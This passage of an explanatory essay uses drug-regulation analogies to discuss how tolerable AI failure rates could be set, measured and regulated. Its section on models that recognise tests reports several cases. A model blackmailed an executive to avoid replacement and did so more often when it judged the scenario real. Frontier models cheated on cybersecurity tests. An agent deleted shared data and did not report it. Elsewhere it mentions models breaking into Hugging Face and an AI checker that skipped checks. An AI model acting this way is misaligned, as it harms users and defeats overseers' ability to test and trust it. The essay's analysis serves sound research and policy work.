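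These totals are only a rough guide, because the scores aren't measurements. A severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. A frequent nuisance that scored 2, 10 and 2 would have the same total as the overdose.

Drug makers use this kind of analysis in their factories. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. Some methods also score detectability, and the guideline notes that detecting problems can make harm less likely even when a method doesn't score it separately. Companies use the scores to rank failures. The guideline sets no total score above which a failure is unacceptable, and leaves the acceptable level of risk to be decided case by case. To set a tolerable failure rate, an assessor therefore needs to estimate the share of errors that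 people catch, rather than rely on a score out of ten.

### The break-even rate when people catch some errors

In the basic break-even formula, *h* was the average harm from an error, whether or not anyone caught it. To show the effect of detectability, let *h* instead be the harm from an error that nobody catches in time, and let *d* be the share of errors that someone does catch. If a caught error costs nothing, the user simply ends up without an answer, and the system breaks even when:

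(1 − *p*) × *b* = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *h*, which gives *p* = *b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *d*) × *h*)

However, users have to spend time checking every answer, including the correct ones. If checking reduces the net benefit of each answer by *k*, the limit becomes (*b* − *k*) ÷ (*b* + (1 − *d*) × *h*). The table uses a benefit of 1 and a harm of 99, and its last column uses a *k* of 0.5.

| Share of errors caught | Tolerable failure rate if checking is free | If checking costs 0.5 per answer |
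|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 50% | 25% |

Catching half of the errors only doubles the acceptable failure rate, whereas raising the share caught from 90% to 99% multiplies it by more than five. When the burden of checking on users is included, catching only half of the errors leaves the acceptable rate about the same as with no checking.

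The acceptable error rate depends on where the assistant is used. The hospital assistant got 2% of its answers about doses wrong. The pharmacist caught 75% of its errors, so with these values and free checking, its limit in the hospital would be 3.9% and it would pass. Parents at home caught 25%, so its limit there would be 1.3% and it would fail.

If checking catches 90% of errors and the effort counts as a loss of 0.5, users should check only when the system is wrong more than about 0.6% of the time, because below that rate the effort outweighs the harm prevented. If the error rate is above 4.6%, they shouldn't use the system at all.

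When the AI replaces people, an assessor should compare the number of uncaught errors from each. Suppose human advisers make 20 errors in 1,000 cases and their colleagues catch half, leaving ten uncaught. If users catch only 20% of the AI's errors, the AI can make at most 12.5 errors per 1,000 cases without leaving more uncaught than the advisers do.

### How many AI errors people catch

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check AI output, for example against other sources online. Researchers test how well checking works by planting errors and counting how many of the errors people find.

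Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts without any edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. Frequent editing doesn't show that clinicians catch errors, though, because a doctor can rewrite a greeting and still overlook a wrong dose.

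Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones, but still too often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated, and few hospitals would use a real product that was wrong so often.

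Doctors with training in AI also follow bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six suggestions. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The effect of reading a wrong suggestion was probably larger than this gap, because half of their suggestions were sound and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

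However, a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 consultations between 13 doctors and simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Seeing the suggestion may have added 17 percentage points, though the difference could be due to chance. The tool still helped overall, as doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the tool's maker.

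Reviewers may also notice an error and do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of planted errors (55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. Yet they rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's.

The next table applies the extended formula to these results, again with a benefit of 1, a harm of 99 and no deduction for checking. A correct mammogram rating after a wrong suggestion counts as a caught error.

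| Who checked | Errors caught | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 1.2% |
| Primary care doctors reading draft messages | About 33% | 1.5% |
| Education experts | 44% | 1.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 1.8% |

With no checking, the limit would be 1%, so none of these groups would justify doubling it. A company that defends a high error rate by saying that "a human reviews every answer" may be assuming a *d* of 90% when the real figure is below 50%.

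Some reviewers do much better. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors who edited it removed the false treatments, and the least experienced left them in. One likely reason these reviewers did better is that they could compare the text with a recording or a patient's record, while a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis has no record of the right answer.

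Omissions are harder to notice, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a high-scoring tool might also waste a lot of an author's time.

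More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' tests of medical AI were also omissions, so the most harmful errors may be among the least likely to be caught. An assessor should estimate *d* separately for severe errors. If users catch nearly every spelling mistake but few missing allergies, an average across all errors will make the product look much safer than it is.

The FDA treats an untested precaution as an uncertainty, and untested human review should be treated the same way. A company can measure *d* by planting errors in its own product and seeing how many its users catch. Until it does, a cautious assessor should set the limit as if users catch none.

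### Whether rarer errors make people careless

As an AI system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors may become harder to catch. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people looked for a letter T among similar shapes, while a mock AI drew a box around what it had supposedly identified as the T. In one experiment with 208 participants, the AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. When there was no T, the AI sometimes drew a box around another shape, an error people could catch just by looking inside the box. They nearly always caught these errors when the AI was 50% accurate, but missed significantly more of them when it was 95% accurate.

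A larger experiment found only a trend in the same direction, so the effect may be small. Participants were also more accurate overall when the AI was more accurate, because they had fewer errors to catch. But when the AI missed a T completely, they were less likely to find it than people who had no AI.

Research on visual search also suggests that people overlook rare things. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% or fewer of images.

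A more accurate model can do more harm if users catch far fewer of its errors. Suppose a legal assistant gets 8% of its answers wrong, and wary users catch 90% of the errors. With a benefit of 1 and a harm of 99, the highest acceptable error rate is 9.2%, so the assistant passes. A new version gets only 2% wrong, but users have come to trust it and catch only 40% of its errors. The limit falls to 1.7%, so the new version fails. Uncaught errors rise from eight to 12 per 1,000 answers, yet a company that tests only the model would report a fourfold improvement. Matzen and colleagues found nothing as drastic as this example.

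Checking less can also be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to waste as little time as possible. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten and missing it wastes 600, checking saves time only when more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, the ideal worker checks just long enough that about 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, whether the AI gets 2% or 30% of them wrong. A better model therefore saves time, but the final work doesn't improve until the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. The exact result depends on simplified assumptions about how people search, and Lijo hasn't tested it on people.

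In the model, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted.

Lijo tested part of this with an AI reviewer checking figures in company reports. The draft was wrong 30% of the time. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer did far fewer checks, and 22.5% of the reports went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A company that uses one model to check another should be careful about what it tells the checker about error rates.

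Consultants showed a similar pattern in a trial that Lijo reanalysed. The researchers deliberately chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 did badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The time saved was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

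Developers can also make errors less visible without meaning to. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a test and the developer's checking tool finds 70. If the developer trains the model until those 70 disappear, the error rate falls by 70%, but the tool still misses the other 30, as many as it missed before. Drug trials have a similar effect. Companies abandon drugs when trials reveal their harms, so the harms that reach patients tend to be ones that trials are bad at finding.

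Companies can try to reduce careless checking. In a set of seven visual search experiments, the only method that helped was showing people short bursts of images with many targets and telling them how they had done, though this also led to more false alarms. An employer could similarly plant errors in an AI system's output, tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed, and remove those errors. This would also give the employer a running estimate of *d*.

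Warnings about particular answers may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. The suggestions for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each suggestion, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. The traffic light directed their attention to the suggestions most likely to be wrong, so they didn't have to check every suggestion equally carefully.

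This matters most where AI output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that showing the system's reasons doesn't reliably prevent this deference and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

### Drug harms also go unnoticed

Drug harms often go unnoticed, contrary to the argument that they are visible and AI errors are hidden. A heart attack caused by rofecoxib looked like any other heart attack, and many patients and doctors never report even the harms they suspect. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The median was still 85% in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

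Later estimates of under-reporting vary. Miller and colleagues (2020) compared reports to the main American vaccine safety system with the number of cases expected from studies of medical records. Depending on the vaccine, the system had received reports of 13–76% of the expected cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and 12–64% of those of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. An assessor therefore can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying every report count by the same number.

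Randomised trials can reveal hidden harms because nobody has to recognise which individual cases the treatment caused. The trial that ended rofecoxib's sales revealed extra heart attacks this way, and a trial of the chest-pain chatbot could reveal extra deaths even if no user ever noticed a wrong answer.

Hidden errors are in some ways easier to study in AI than in drugs, because the company can keep the conversations. But those records help only if a reviewer can find out the right answer. A missed heart attack will usually show up in hospital records, but when a hiring program rejects a good applicant, there is no evidence of how well they would have done the job. The employer would have to create that evidence, for example by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants without telling the interviewers what the program had decided. For some uses, such as advice on whether to end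 a marriage, nobody may ever know the right answer, so a failure rate would mean little.

### Models that recognise a test

A more serious difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug's chemistry is the same in a trial as in ordinary use, even if patients behave differently, for example by taking their pills more regularly. An AI model's output depends on its input, which may contain clues that the situation is a test, so the model may behave differently when it is tested.

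In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else could explain part of the gap. The scenario was also contrived and the model is now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models behave in ordinary use.

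If a model recognises tests, even a large test without failures may prove little. Suppose a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures. By the rule of three, it could normally claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90% of the conversations as tests and behaved unusually well in them, only the other 300 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the company could claim only a rate below 1 in 100. It usually wouldn't know how many conversations the model had recognised.

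Models can also find a shortcut to a good test score without behaving differently elsewhere. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in a set of British government cybersecurity tests tried banned shortcuts. When the testers asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI, which ran the tests, uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. It warns that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and can mislead users in tasks where success is hard to verify.

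AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for 20 models, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates from Gray Swan's scenarios don't show how often the models recognise a test or cheat real customers, but the lowest ones suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

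Cheating can also lower *d*, because the result looks like success. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted 9,100 MB of shared data that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The user would see the extra space and have no reason to look further. If the agent had instead reported that it couldn't free enough space, the failure would have been easy to notice and would have done less harm.

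Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an emissions test and cut pollution during it. The European Union has since required emissions tests on ordinary roads as well as in laboratories. An AI regulator could likewise require the company to measure the failure rate in a random sample of real conversations and compare it with the rate in its tests. A large gap might mean that the model detected the tests or that the test cases were too easy. Either way, the regulator should judge the product by its failure rate in real use.

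## General-purpose AI: products with no fixed list of uses

To measure an AI system's failure rate in real use, a regulator must first decide which use to measure. This is easy for the chest-pain chatbot, which has one use, but much harder for a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and is built into many different products. The legal side of drug regulation may also be hard to apply to such a model, because the FDA's power to refuse a drug depends on facts about the drug industry that may not hold for AI.

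### Six conditions for drug-style approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the conditions an industry must meet for approval regulation to work. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The paper lists six conditions that drugs largely meet. The last column applies them to general-purpose models at the end of 2026.

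| Condition | Drugs | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can identify the product | A molecule, which stays the same | Unclear, because new instructions, safeguards or tools can change a model's risks |
| Regulators can identify the firms | Each drug has a sponsor that files the application | Yes for the developers of leading models, but not for everyone who modifies or deploys them |
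| Tests can measure the risks | Researchers know where to look for most harms, such as liver damage | Yes for common errors in a stated use, but not for rare disasters |
| Regulators can see testing | Companies need the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people | Developers run most tests in private |
| Regulators can see development | Insurers and pharmacies deal in recognised products, so secret sales are difficult | Large training runs need big data centres, but small modifications are easy to hide |
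| The industry and professions support the rules | A manageable number of companies, with doctors and pharmacists controlling use | Few leading developers, but no profession stands between a chatbot and its users |

The product is hard to identify even when a company is open about what it sells. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with two sets of safeguards. If a regulator approved the underlying model, both would go on sale. If it approved each product separately, it would have to decide whether every change to the safeguards created a new product. Carpenter and Ezell add that the FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but reports about different versions of a model may not be comparable.

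An unreleased AI model can cause harm because thieves can copy it and its developer can use it, whereas a drug that fails in development usually goes unused and harms nobody else. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during a test.

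Even drug regulators can't enforce everything. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no AI regulator has a similar staff.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for AI. They note that American drug law began in 1906 without a veto, which was added in the 1930s as pharmacology and testing improved. They see the main obstacles for AI as the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of well-defined risks that researchers can measure in large samples.

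Most of their conditions are about policing an industry. A hospital that wants to set a tolerable failure rate needs to know which product it is judging and how to measure that product's failures, but not what every laboratory is developing. The first two are difficult if the product has no fixed use.

### A 1% average that hides a 20% error rate

The argument against setting a failure rate for a general-purpose model has two premises and a conclusion:

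1. A tolerable failure rate depends on the benefit of a correct answer, the harm from a wrong one and the comparator, which all differ between uses.
2. A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list.
3. So no single rate can show whether the model fails too often.

Suppose a general chatbot gives a million answers a week, divided as follows (all figures are invented):

| Use | Answers per week | Error rate | Wrong answers |
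|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 580,000 | 0.5% | 2,900 |
| General knowledge | 310,000 | 1% | 3,100 |
| Computer code | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 |
| Doses of medicines | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| All uses | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |

The developer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 1%, but a parent asking about a child's medicine would get a wrong answer one time in five. If the developer halved the error rate for writing tasks while the rate for doses rose to 30%, the overall rate would fall to 0.96%, even though the dangerous errors had become more common. If people instead asked ten times as many questions about doses, the overall rate would rise to about 2.6% without any change in the model.

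A random sample of conversations might not reveal the problem. Among 1,000 answers, about ten would concern doses, and two of those would be wrong. A reviewer would find about ten errors and could easily miss that two came from the few answers about doses.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only a single acceptable failure rate for the whole model, not a separate rate for each use. Regulators could still set rates for finished products, for a list of dangerous uses, or for failures that matter wherever the model is used.

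### Applications, listed uses and the model itself

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said it would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not the foundation model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies build on. When a company turns one into a chest-pain chatbot, it adds a specific use, a group of users and a comparator, which the model lacked, so the same model can pass in one application and fail in another.

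This works less well when the application is itself broad. ChatGPT, for example, is a finished product with no single use. The FDA acknowledges that a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to MedTech Dive. The company that makes an application may also be unable to test or repair the model inside it. Carpenter and Ezell note that such companies often have less expertise than the model's developer and no access to the developer's confidential information.

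The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already covers, or its use can appear on a list of sensitive areas and specific uses within them.

A short list of uses can cover most of the harm if the harm is concentrated in those uses. Suppose a wrong dose does 99 units of harm and any other error does one. Then, in the example above, answers about doses make up 1% of all answers but account for 96% of the harm. A regulator could require the developer to meet a strict limit on dose errors and leave the other uses to customers' judgement.

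However, people will find dangerous uses that aren't on the list. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that companies may describe their products in ways that avoid a stricter category. A list doesn't set the acceptable failure rates either. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. A regulator could use the break-even formula to calculate a rate for each listed use, but would still have to choose the values to put into it.

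Limits on the model itself make sense for failures that matter in almost any application, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. Having 1,000 companies test the same model for this would be wasteful, and most couldn't do it well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses this approach for the most capable models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the four risks the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

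A failure rate per answer would be misleading for failures in which the model helps with a dangerous request. Suppose one request in 100,000 seeks help with something dangerous, and the model complies with 10% of those requests. It then fails in one answer in a million, but if it gives a billion answers a day, it helps with 1,000 dangerous requests daily. A regulator should therefore measure how often the model complies when the request is dangerous, and separately estimate how many such requests it receives.

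A regulator could combine all of these approaches by setting acceptable failure rates for medical applications, checking a few uses of general chatbots more strictly, and placing limits on the model itself to address weapons risks. Gradual harms would still be hard to cover. Ziosi and colleagues note that some harms build up over many conversations, while developers mostly test short exchanges. A chatbot that slowly makes a lonely person more isolated might never give an answer that a reviewer would mark as wrong.

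### Master files and updates from the supplier

The maker of the chest-pain chatbot would probably rent its model from a larger developer, so both the maker and FDA reviewers might know little about how the model was trained. The FDA has therefore suggested voluntary "foundation model device master files", in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. Device makers could refer to this information in their own applications with the developer's permission. Drug regulators already use similar files for ingredient suppliers that want to keep their manufacturing methods confidential.

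According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health tests and for different patient groups, its safeguards and the developer's commitments about updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

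A file submitted by the model's developer would save 50 device makers from each trying to answer the same questions about the model. But the device makers might never see the file, in which case they couldn't use its list of known failures to design better tests. A developer that earns little from medicine also has little reason to submit one.

The supplier can also change the model after the application is on sale. American drug law sorts manufacturing changes by how likely they are to affect the drug. A company needs permission before a major change but can report a minor one in its next annual report. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a similar range of options for AI, from a note in the device maker's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change.

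A device maker may also be able to use a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the device maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that plans its own updates, but a device maker can hardly specify what another company will do. Changes to generative AI may also be hard to specify in advance, as Hall Render points out.

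Suppose the supplier of the chest-pain chatbot's model releases a version that is better at most tasks but misses 7% of emergencies instead of 4%. The city's limit is 5.4%. If the company reran its original test of 100 emergencies, the new version would have a 29% chance of missing five or fewer and appearing to pass. Running it silently alongside the nurse line for about four weeks would give a much clearer answer. The company therefore needs a contract that gives it notice of updates and keeps the old version available for at least a month. Covington reports that the FDA asked about using contracts and technical controls for this purpose.

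Lenz points out that current quality rules call for new checks when a company changes a device's design, but that a generative AI product's performance may drift without any distinct change. To catch this, the company could run the same few hundred cases every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. This would often reveal that something had changed, though it wouldn't prove that the product was still good enough.

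### People who never chose the product

The harms of general-purpose AI often fall on people who gain nothing from it, such as the victim of a scam that a chatbot helped to write.

Drug regulators have some experience with weighing harm to people other than the patient. When the FDA assesses an opioid painkiller, it considers addiction and overdose among people who take someone else's pills, as well as among patients. The oral polio vaccine contained a weakened live virus that could spread from a vaccinated child to other people. The virus usually protected them, but in very rare cases it caused paralysis. The United States stopped using the oral vaccine in 2000, by which time the country had been free of wild polio for years and an injected vaccine gave protection without that risk.

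These precedents are only partial. Carpenter and Ezell note that when a medical product carries a risk of infection, specialists often know at least some of the warning signs, and they know roughly how an infection spreads. AI can harm outsiders in many more ways, some of which may be new.

It is also hard to say how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. Suppose an assistant is worth $20 a year to each of a million users, but also lets fraudsters take an additional $5 million a year from 2,500 people. The total benefit is $20 million a year, so the assistant easily passes an ordinary benefit-risk test, even though each victim loses $2,000 and gains nothing. If the regulator counted only the people at risk, as with the insurer's software, it would allow no additional fraud, and by the same standard it would have to ban email and telephones because fraudsters use them too.

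Many safety regulators use a rule between these extremes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. If a $200,000 filter would stop half the fraud, the developer would have to install it, even though the assistant already passed the benefit-risk test without it. Critics say the principle is vague and can stifle innovation. It also does nothing for the people who are still defrauded, and someone would need to compensate them.

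A regulator would still have to decide which outsiders the limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could include people harmed by malicious users but exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. They accept that such distinctions can be blurry. The exclusion is practical, because almost any useful technology puts somebody out of work, but it leaves other laws to address a large effect.

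### Failures that happen together

AI failures can be linked because millions of people may use the same model at the same time. By contrast, a drug that causes liver failure in one patient usually doesn't become more likely to cause it in the next.

Suppose hospitals use one model to check a million prescriptions a day, and on average it makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000. If the errors are independent, there will be about 100 a day and almost never more than 150. Now suppose the model has only one fault, which causes a dangerous error in every prescription on one day in 10,000. The average is still 100 errors a day, but hospitals would see none for about 27 years on average, then a million in one day, far more cases than they could treat.

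Linked failures also make a test less informative, as does rewording the same scenario many times. If a fault depends on the date, a million correct answers on the same day count as one successful trial.

Drugs sometimes fail this way too. In 2007 and 2008, contaminated batches of heparin, a blood thinner, caused severe reactions in many American patients, and dozens died. Regulators limit such failures by testing and tracing batches so that companies can recall the bad ones. Hospitals could limit similar AI failures by keeping a second model from another developer, although models trained on similar data may share some faults.

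The problem can spread across products from unrelated companies because they use the same supplier's model. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, the insurance company AIUC asked for better ways to measure how shared suppliers could cause linked failures. A regulator could start by limiting both the average failure rate and the number of people one fault could affect at once.

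Misuse also differs from a side effect because someone is trying to cause it. When the FDA approved the opioid OxyContin in 1995, the label stated that the drug's slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse. People learned to crush the tablets to get the full dose at once. A trial in patients who swallowed the tablets whole couldn't have measured how often others would crush them.

AI developers face many more attempts of this kind, and each one takes the attacker very little effort. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from leading companies. An average failure rate over ordinary conversations gives little information about such attacks. It is more useful to measure how many attempts or hours a skilled attacker needs, and then estimate how many people are willing to put in that much work.

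### Catastrophic risk

Benefit-risk assessment works best when the worst outcome is limited and researchers can estimate its probability. Both conditions may fail for the most extreme AI risks, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems.

Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medical care, but might also cause a disaster. The expected benefit equals the expected harm when the annual probability of the disaster is 1,000 divided by the number of deaths it would cause:

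| Deaths in the disaster | Highest acceptable probability per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| 8 billion, plus everyone who would have lived later | No stable figure |

The result depends almost entirely on how bad the disaster might be, and in the last row there is no agreed limit on how much harm to count.

The actual probability is just as uncertain. Suppose a pessimist puts the annual chance of human extinction at 1 in 10,000, or 800,000 expected deaths a year, and an optimist puts it at 1 in a billion, or eight expected deaths a year. The pessimist would ban the model and the optimist would release it. They couldn't settle the dispute by observation in time, because by the rule of three, it would take 24 million years without a disaster to show that the chance was below 1 in 8 million a year.

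Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between events that people can list but can't assign a probability to, and events that nobody has imagined. Regulators may overlook the second kind even when they test for disasters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. But Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the harshest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. Almost any powerful technology would fail under that standard, and banning it would have downsides too.

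### Proposals for absolute limits

Other industries often set a fixed limit on the probability of a disaster instead of weighing benefits in each case. Koessler and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

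They propose similar limits for the most advanced AI. Each limit would set a maximum probability for a given harm, such as the largest acceptable increase in the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Regulators would weigh the benefits when choosing the limit, not each time a company wanted to release something. This makes it harder for a company to argue, just before a launch, that the benefits justify the risk.

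Koessler and colleagues don't think companies can rely on such limits yet, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They recommend using the limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. Testing whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon is much easier than estimating how many people would follow them. But a capability is only a rough guide to risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

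Copying a number from another industry wouldn't settle where to put the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a 100,000-fold difference.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) cover a wider set of harms, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks, because they think a focus on dangerous capabilities neglects harms that build up slowly. They also doubt that estimates for rare or new disasters would give a clear line, because the estimates might span a very broad range. They therefore recommend a margin of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They offer recommendations for developers and governments to adapt, but say they don't explicitly draw red lines.

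A margin of safety can make a limit usable when estimates vary widely. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million and experts' estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. With the limit alone, it is unclear whether the model passes. If the rule requires even the highest credible estimate to be below the limit, the model fails until its developer produces better evidence or better safeguards. But someone has to decide which estimates are credible, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have a reason to produce low ones.

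The EU's code of practice goes furthest towards putting such limits into effect. Companies that sign it commit to keeping the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following the code meets the matching parts of the AI Act (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing them.

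The code leaves each company to set its own acceptable level of risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that the code requires each company to define measurable tiers of risk and the point at which risk becomes unacceptable, but gives too little guidance on how to do so. This is rather like letting a drug company choose its own non-inferiority margin. The requirement still has some value, because a company has to state its limit before a decision. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining "unacceptable" forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

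Companies have mostly avoided stating what probability of severe harm they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance. The policy defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state how likely that harm would have to be for the company to hold back a model. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often omit this margin.

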